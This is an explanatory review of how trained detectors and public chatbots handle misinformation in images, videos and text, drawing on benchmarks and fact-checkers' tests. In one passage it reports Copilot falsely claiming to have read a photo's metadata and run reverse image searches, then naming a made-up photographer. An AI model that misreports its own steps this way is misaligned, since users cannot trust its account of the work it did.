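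Models may follow the text when it contradicts the picture. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, gave 11 models messages that contradicted what a picture clearly showed. Performance fell by more than 48% on average after a single round. The messages were designed to persuade, so an ordinary caption would probably have a weaker effect.

People can also generate a picture to match a false claim. In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made images for false claims in formats such as news pages and official documents, and these images received high credibility ratings. A model that only checks whether the picture fits the text would not flag them.

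## General models against detectors trained for the task

Training on MR2 raised LLaMA2's accuracy to about 95%, far above any zero-shot score on that dataset. Models not trained for the task may do worse because they lack facts, such as who appears in a photo. Or they may know enough but, without practice at the task, misjudge how a dataset assigns its labels. A few thousand labelled posts teach a model little about the events in other posts, so a large gain from training suggests that the model lacked practice rather than facts.

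But a detector can also learn traces of how a dataset was made, as probably happened with MMFakeBench. Unlike those traces, an understanding of what makes a post misleading should also help on data from another source.

### SNIFFER and GPT-4V

Qi, Yan and colleagues (*SNIFFER*, 2024) turned the open-weight model InstructBLIP into a detector of out-of-context images. They tested it on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of photos and captions from four news organisations. In half of the 7,264 test pairs, a program had replaced the photo with a similar one from a different event.

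Both training stages changed only the component that passes visual information to the language model. The first stage used about 370,000 news photos with their captions to teach the model to write, for example, "Donald Trump" instead of "man". The second used 71,072 labelled photo-caption pairs. For each mismatched pair, GPT-4 compared the caption with the photo's original caption, without access to the photo itself, and described what did not match.

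The finished system also receives text from web pages where the photo has appeared, along with the names that Google's image recognition attaches to the photo. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Mismatched pairs caught | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, untrained | 47.4 | 4.6 | 90.3 |
| News stage only | 49.3 | 9.4 | 89.2 |
| Task stage only | 82.5 | 75.3 | 89.7 |
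| Both stages | 83.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Both stages and Google's names | 88.2 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| Full system with web text | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.8 |

Training the model on names added two points, and training it on the task added 35. Some of the 35 points may come from learning to answer the question at all. In an example in the supplement to *SNIFFER*, the untrained model was asked whether a photo fitted a caption about the Saturn V rocket and only repeated the dates. Knowledge still mattered after training, since supplying names from Google added another five points.

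Web text could replace much of the training. InstructBLIP reached 84.5% accuracy with web text and no training for the task. But fewer than 60% of the pairs had web text, so a model that guessed on the rest would have scored below 80% even if it got every pair with web text right. The 84.5% probably covers only the pairs with web text, unless the lack of web text also helped the model classify the others.

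Qi and colleagues also gave 400 of the pairs to GPT-4V, which scored 75.5% against SNIFFER's 86.8%. SNIFFER got 45 more pairs right, 41 of them genuine, so the two models performed almost equally on the mismatched pairs.

According to the supplement, GPT-4V raises false alarms because it treats a news photo as suspect when key elements of the story are missing. It rejected a correctly captioned photo of passengers stranded outside Guangzhou railway station because the crowd looked orderly and no platforms, tracks or trains were visible. Many real news photos leave out such things, as did the beached whale photo that MERIT got wrong.

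This reflects a lack of training on the task more than a lack of facts. In another case, GPT-4V's knowledge helped it infer from a man's clothes and the light security that a photo did not show the pope, while SNIFFER accepted the photo and caption as a match. GPT-4V received the same prompts as SNIFFER, so adding a sentence about how loosely news photos fit their captions might have prevented some of its false alarms.

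### Trained detectors on other datasets

SNIFFER's accuracy fell to 74.0% on VERITE, a set of real out-of-context images from Snopes and Reuters. *Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on artificial mismatches may learn patterns that do not appear in real misinformation.

Yan and colleagues, who include SNIFFER's makers, later trained the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5 on 198,000 examples of several kinds of misinformation to create TRUST-VL. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of TRUST-VL, SNIFFER and two closed-source models not trained for the task.

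| Dataset | Used to train TRUST-VL | SNIFFER | TRUST-VL | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | yes | 88.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Factify2 (false text) | yes | 61.0 | 99.5 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| DGM4 (edited faces) | yes | 47.2 | 88.5 | 57.1 | 50.1 |
| MOCHEG (false text) | no | 53.8 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| Fakeddit (edited pictures) | no | 53.5 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| VERITE (out-of-context images) | no | 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.5 | 71.8 |

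On its own training dataset, SNIFFER led GPT-4V by 11 points but led the later GPT-4o and o1 by only about two. It did little better than guessing on edited pictures, which it was not designed to detect.

TRUST-VL beat o1 by 38 points at detecting edited faces, a skill that general models evidently lack and that training can teach. Its lead over o1 was two points or less on MOCHEG and VERITE, which it had not trained on, and that is within sampling error because each set has only 400 posts. Its nine-point lead on Fakeddit's edited pictures is more convincing.

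In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure models' factual knowledge separately from their ability to detect misinformation. Two small open-weight models averaged 96% on 200 multiple-choice questions about politics, culture, science and history. Yet the much larger Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored only 61.3% on NewsCLIPpings and 51.6% on DGM4 without training for the task. Shen and colleagues conclude that such models have the knowledge but do not notice when a post conflicts with it.

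The quiz is a weak test of that claim because a model could answer every question like "Which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2024?" and still fail to recognise a local politician in a photo. The detection scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In Yan and colleagues' test, an older Qwen model reached 70.9% on NewsCLIPpings, nearly ten points more than its far larger successor scored here, perhaps because of outside evidence or a better prompt.

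CORE, the paper's own method, trains a small model on 14,000 fakes, each annotated with the two things that conflict, such as a US president and a football award. In a transfer test, each detector was trained on 3,000 examples from three datasets and tested on a fourth. HAMMER is an older detector that doesn't use a large language model. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

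| Test dataset | HAMMER, trained on the other three | CORE, trained on the other three | Qwen3-VL, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 50.3 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| DGM4 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 51.6 |
| MMFakeBench | 54.1 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| MDSM (edited pictures with matching text) | 46.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |

HAMMER did worse than the untrained model on all four. CORE stayed five to seven points ahead on three of them, which is good for a three-billion-parameter model, but the scores are low. Always answering "fake" would score 70% on MMFakeBench.

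### A benchmark with five labels

*Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* introduced OmniFake, a dataset of 98,592 posts that mixes human-made misinformation from Reddit with AI-made alterations. It also introduced UMFDet, a detector with only 0.7 billion parameters. A model has to classify each post as real, human-made misinformation, or altered by AI in its picture, its text or both. The table gives F1 for each label.

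| System | Real | Human-made | Picture altered | Text altered | Both altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMFDet, trained | 89.9 | 86.9 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| HAMMER, trained | 81.9 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 60.6 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 35.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, zero-shot | 47.2 | 38.1 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 43.9 |

The paper gives UMFDet's average as 82.2, but that figure appears to weight each label by its number of posts, while the other systems' averages weight all labels equally. With equal weights, UMFDet averages 77.6, and its lead over HAMMER shrinks from 11 points to about seven. It still leads the zero-shot models by more than 30 points. Gemini 2.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-VL2 both scored about 43 to 44, so being closed-source brought no advantage.

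Much of that gap probably comes from the labels. A model may detect that a headline is false but have little basis for telling whether a person or a program wrote it. Eight master's students who classified 600 of the posts got only 40% right, and they too confused human-made posts with altered text. Even UMFDet often mislabeled altered text as human-made misinformation.

UMFDet lost its lead on datasets it had not been trained on. After training on OmniFake alone, it reached 61.1% real-or-fake accuracy on MMFakeBench, where Yan and colleagues had measured 83.1% for GPT-4o without task-specific training. On DGM4, the OmniFake-trained version scored 53.2%, compared with 62.1% for GPT-4o, also untrained for the task. UMFDet scored 83.1% when trained on DGM4 itself. It classified 52 of 100 newly collected news items correctly, and two other trained detectors got 48 and 47 right.

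### What ordinary scores hide

In September 2026, Sharma and Patil ran 3,375 experiments with trained detectors on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench, a collection of news articles with pictures. They asked which patterns hold across datasets, when picture and text complement each other, which components matter most, and whether designs that work well on one dataset also work well on a new one. Instead of a large language model, each detector uses an existing image encoder and text encoder, both left unchanged, and a small classifier trained on the dataset.

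The choice of image encoder mattered most. Within a dataset, the best and worst of the five differed by an average of 7.5 points of macro-precision (precision averaged over the labels). The choice of classifier made a difference of 5.3 points, and the text encoder and the method of combining image and text each made a difference of about two. SigLIP was the best image encoder, and feeding image and text features into a single classifier worked better than combining two separate predictions.

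These detectors depend more on pictures than on text, which a normal test score would not show. Removing the picture lowered macro-precision by 13.4 points on average, while removing the text lowered it by only 4.8. On VLDBench, removing the text lowered it by just 1.4 points, so those detectors can hardly have been checking the articles' claims. The experiment may exaggerate the dependence on pictures, because Sharma and Patil removed them only at test time, from classifiers trained on both pictures and text.

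The larger hidden failure was that detectors transferred poorly to new datasets, where their macro-precision fell by between 8 and 36 points. With the best way of combining the inputs, detectors trained on MiRAGeNews averaged 89% accuracy on that dataset, but those trained on VLDBench reached only 51% on the same posts. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews were 45% accurate on VLDBench. Most of the design advantages also shrank on new datasets. SigLIP's lead over the next-best image encoder, for example, fell from 1.8 points to 0.2, which is not statistically significant.

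General models could in principle avoid this problem because they have not been trained for the task on any of these collections. Sharma and Patil did not include any general models for comparison.

### When the event is new

*Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared small trained models with zero-shot language models on events missing from the small models' training data. The models and data are text-based, so the results don't show how well either kind detects misinformation in images. One test set has 469 tweets from the Pheme collection about the 2015 Germanwings plane crash, and the other has 1,426 tweets from Twitter16. The table gives accuracy in percent.

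| System | Pheme | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on other events | 71.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), zero-shot | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3, four solved examples | 54.9 | 62.2 |
| RoBERTa and Llama 3 combined (MRCD) | 78.8 | 77.2 |

RoBERTa, a small text model, beat both language models even though the events were new to it. The language models were trained years after the 2015 crash, so it was not new to them, but any information they retained about it did not help.

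The labels are a likely reason. Zhou and colleagues label 1,972 of the Pheme posts fake and 3,830 real, which matches Pheme's division into rumours and non-rumours. Pheme counts a story as a rumour if it was unconfirmed when people posted it, and some of those stories turned out to be true. A language model that correctly called one of them real would be marked wrong. When given solved examples, Llama 3 gave roughly 90% of the posts the same label, apparently "real".

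MRCD, the combined system, supplies the language model Llama 3 with related news articles and Wikipedia entries. When Llama 3 and RoBERTa give a post the same label and RoBERTa is at least 80% confident, the system adds the post and its label to a pool. RoBERTa trains on the pool, Llama 3 receives examples from it, and both models classify the remaining posts again.

Removing Wikipedia lowered accuracy by only one to two points, while removing the repeated rounds lowered it by seven points on Pheme and nine on Twitter16. Practice on posts about the event therefore helped more than background facts, at least with these small or dated language models. But it requires hundreds of such posts, which nobody has in a rumour's first minutes. Accuracy on Twitter16 peaked after three rounds and then declined as wrong labels entered the pool. Zhou and colleagues used three rounds, which may make the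 result look better than it is.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open-weight model this way, and the time and hardware required are modest. SNIFFER's two training stages took 16 hours, and UMFDet's training used four consumer graphics cards. Training can also work with few labels. CORE reached 64.3% on NewsCLIPpings with 100 labelled pairs and 70.9% with 500. For a newsroom that faces one recurring kind of fake, such as edited faces, a small trained model can be much better than a large general one.

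These detectors still depend partly on closed-source models. GPT-4 wrote the explanations used to train SNIFFER, GPT-4o wrote those for TRUST-VL, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped annotate CORE's examples.

It is still unclear whether a trained open-weight model can beat the best general models on fresh posts. None of these studies trained a closed-source model on the same examples, so their results can't separate the effect of training from the effect of using an open-weight model. The closed-source models they tested are also older than those of late 2026. GPT-4o with web search had already reached 88.6% on *XFacta* without training on the task.

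The tests on recent material are very small. CORE caught 74 of 100 fakes, mostly from 2025, while the next-best detector caught 52. But the set contained no genuine posts, so a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%. Researchers could run a better test with VeriTaS by training an open-weight model on the older quarters, then comparing it on a later quarter with models not trained for the task, giving all of them the same search tool.

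## Checks of chatbots in public use

Few people who doubt a picture have a trained detector, but most can ask a chatbot. After Donald Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, X users shared a picture that seemed to show Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at the table. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) identifies it as AI-generated. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), X's chatbot, Grok, repeatedly called the picture authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said there was not enough evidence.

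Earlier that month, Novak (2026) asked chatbots about an AI-generated picture of Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course, in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*. ChatGPT, which had seemed good at detection in the dinner case, leaned towards "real", as did Copilot and Claude. Claude pointed to consistent lighting and well-formed hands. Gemini found no SynthID watermark but said that AI might have made the picture.

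In these checks, a journalist or fact-checker takes a post that is circulating, asks a chatbot about it much as a user would, usually with web search on, and reads the answer. A benchmark instead tests a model on hundreds of claims with fixed labels in a controlled format. The checks show what a user would have been told, how confidently, and for what reasons. They can rarely be used to estimate an error rate, because the cases are few and fact-checkers tend to choose posts that have already fooled people. A chatbot that fails on half of those posts might do much better on the pictures people ordinarily ask about.

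### Full Fact's questions before and after its own articles

Full Fact (2026) reported in August that its fact-checkers had collected 39 major errors over five months from chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. The fact-checkers asked the chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after writing about them.

The researchers queried the chatbots through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, and supplied links to posts instead of image files. The answers may therefore differ from those in the consumer apps, which can have different instructions and search tools. A model that couldn't open a link would also not have received the image, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that it misinterpreted the image.

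In many of the errors, the chatbot accepted a fake. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash said that AI-generated videos of Muslim crowds praying in London streets were real. In other cases the footage was genuine but the chatbot misidentified the event. Grok called footage of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn a city council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook it for a parish council meeting that had gone viral years earlier. The chatbots also made errors about plain text. For example, Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

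The table shows four items that still produced errors after Full Fact had written about them.

| Item | Wrong before the article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
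| Video of a September 2025 march, taken for one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

On these four items, wrong answers fell from 12 to 5. Other items are missing from the later list, including a fake picture of Earth behind a moon crater that ChatGPT and two versions of Gemini had misjudged. If Full Fact repeated every question to every model, most of the errors disappeared.

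Full Fact's articles are only one possible reason for the change in answers. A chatbot with search could find them, but it could also find later reports from other outlets. And chatbots sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documented that in March, Grok gave three conflicting accounts of one video of an attack on an Iranian school.

The remaining errors show that a published correction does not always reach the user. Both marches in the third row took place after January 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated training cutoff, so the model needed outside evidence to tell them apart. Grok first claimed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article, it made a new mistake, saying that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. That had been true until January 2026, and the mistake may have come from old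 training data.

### Asking where a photograph came from

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a more systematic test in 2025, giving seven chatbots ten news photos by professional photojournalists (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). They asked the chatbots whether each photo was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could find all this fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

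The seven chatbots gave the right place, date and photographer in only 14 of 280 queries (5%). GPT-5, the newest model tested, did so just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 queries, GPT-5 accounted for at least 11 of the 14 successes, and the other six chatbots together had at most three.

The standard is strict, because anyone who wants to show that a photo has been reused out of context needs the place or the date but seldom the photographer's name, which the chatbots got wrong most often. In a separate series of 500 tests by the investigative group Bellingcat, which covered only where photos were taken, ChatGPT's o4-mini-high clearly did best and beat Google Lens, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Skill at recognising places evidently doesn't carry over to recognising fakes, since in the Tow Center's test the same model called six of the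 ten genuine photos AI-generated, more than any other chatbot.

All seven chatbots called at least one genuine photo AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a photo of destruction in Gaza because it had not found the picture in reputable outlets, although Reuters had published it. MERIT made a similar mistake when it treated a lack of search results as evidence against the Gator Bowl story.

### From a flooded street in Valencia to Venice

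One of the ten photos, taken by Alberto Saiz for the Associated Press, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Two of the chatbots started from similar clues but reached different answers.

In one photo, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, identified a car's Spanish-format number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water. It inferred that the photo showed the Valencia flood, searched for photographers who had covered the flood and named the right one. This was the only one of the ten photos that this version of Perplexity got completely right.

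Grok, in its Deep Research mode, identified many of the same clues but also read the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt. It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it chose floods in Venice.

Grok gave too much weight to a souvenir shirt in the image and then searched the wrong city. It did not misread the image, since it made out even the lettering on the shirt. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because it had noticed other clues, including the number plate and the buildings.

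Most of the chatbots wrote a description of the picture and searched for that, but one description can fit many photos. An earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco with a collapsed ceiling was misidentified as a kitchen in Ukraine damaged by shelling. Reverse image search would have made the guesswork unnecessary, because it finds articles that printed the Valencia photo with its credit. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to search this way, which may partly explain its lead.

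This diagnosis relies on the steps that Grok displayed, and chatbots can misreport their steps. Copilot claimed to have read a photo's metadata and run the photo through three reverse image search engines, but the file contained no such metadata. The photo showed an earthquake in Myanmar, but Copilot concluded that "John Smith" had taken it at a cathedral in Moscow.

On 8 March 2026, a Turkish-language account on X posted a video of a burning building in Glasgow and described it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. In replies to users, Grok also identified the fire as a blaze in Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). When another user asked about a genuine photo of the same fire, Grok labelled it AI-generated.

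Background knowledge could not have helped with a fire that had only just happened. Evidence was available, because the BBC had used the same clip, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that X's moderation system was already showing some users a correction. But Grok's answer about the video added almost nothing to the false caption. Grok may have misread the footage, searched badly or repeated the post.

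A tool built on reverse image search can still go wrong when a language model summarises the results. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a railway carriage. Google Lens's AI overview called it a "still from a BBC news report" and linked to a BBC article that confirmed a real attack on a train but not the picture. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in *XFacta* when text search confirmed the event behind an out-of-context image.

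### Recognising AI-generated videos

In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl tested three chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026). They used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating false claims already in circulation. Sora puts a visible logo on its videos, so they used a free tool to make a second copy of each without it. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot with the logo and 40 without.

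| Chatbot | Recognised as AI-generated, no logo | Recognised as AI-generated, with logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Grok | 2 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Most of the success in the last column therefore depended on the logo. The logo did not always help Grok, which attributed one video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. The logo also seemed to make the chatbots search more thoroughly for fact-checks of the claims.

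The test counts refusals to answer as failures and includes no genuine videos, so it cannot measure false alarms. In one case, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, Thompson reports that ChatGPT also failed to recognise a still image it had made moments earlier. His tests for *The New York Times* covered more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, which overall did better on real images than on fakes.

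Specialised detectors also make mistakes. NewsGuard (2026) ran 15 genuine photos of the US-Iran war through five of them, and in 13% of the results the photo was wrongly classified as AI-generated.

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, says watermarks have become more useful since January because OpenAI has adopted SynthID. OpenAI's checking tool handles still images and audio but not video. Gemini's check recognises only content from Google's tools, and Lead Stories (2026) notes that a missing watermark can mean that someone used a different tool. Gemini's failure to find one in the golf course picture was therefore very weak evidence that the picture was real.

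### Why chatbots did better on foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better in a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Claude and Meta AI, with web access.

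On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery. Ordinary search engines left a false story completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. A search engine was counted as doing so when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story.

The scoring was strict, counting an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Lenient scoring would have widened the gap between this result and those for pictures.

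The result was probably better mainly because all the questions were text. A question about a monastery contains the words needed to find reports on it, but a chatbot given a picture first has to work out what to search for. NewsGuard's video test is the closest comparison, since it also used false claims the company had collected. But that test was half a year older, and a chatbot could pass only by recognising that AI had made the video.

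Timing may also have helped. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers asked about them in mid-July, when NewsGuard already had fact-check reports on all 15. Full Fact, by contrast, asked some of its questions before it had written anything about the claims. NPR also cites a working paper by the political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack and colleagues, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce, as they usually are in a rumour's first hours.

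The choice of cases makes the comparison less certain. Every story in NPR's test was false, so the test can't measure how often a chatbot would reject a true one, as Grok did with the Glasgow photo. State propaganda may also be easier to recognise by its source. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Full Fact's 39 cases are all errors, and chatbots may have answered many similar questions correctly.

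Full Fact has since begun testing chatbots more regularly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 text questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive topics no model repeated the core misinformation. The most common faults included giving outdated facts and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily also exposed a few clear inconsistencies that a single check would have missed.
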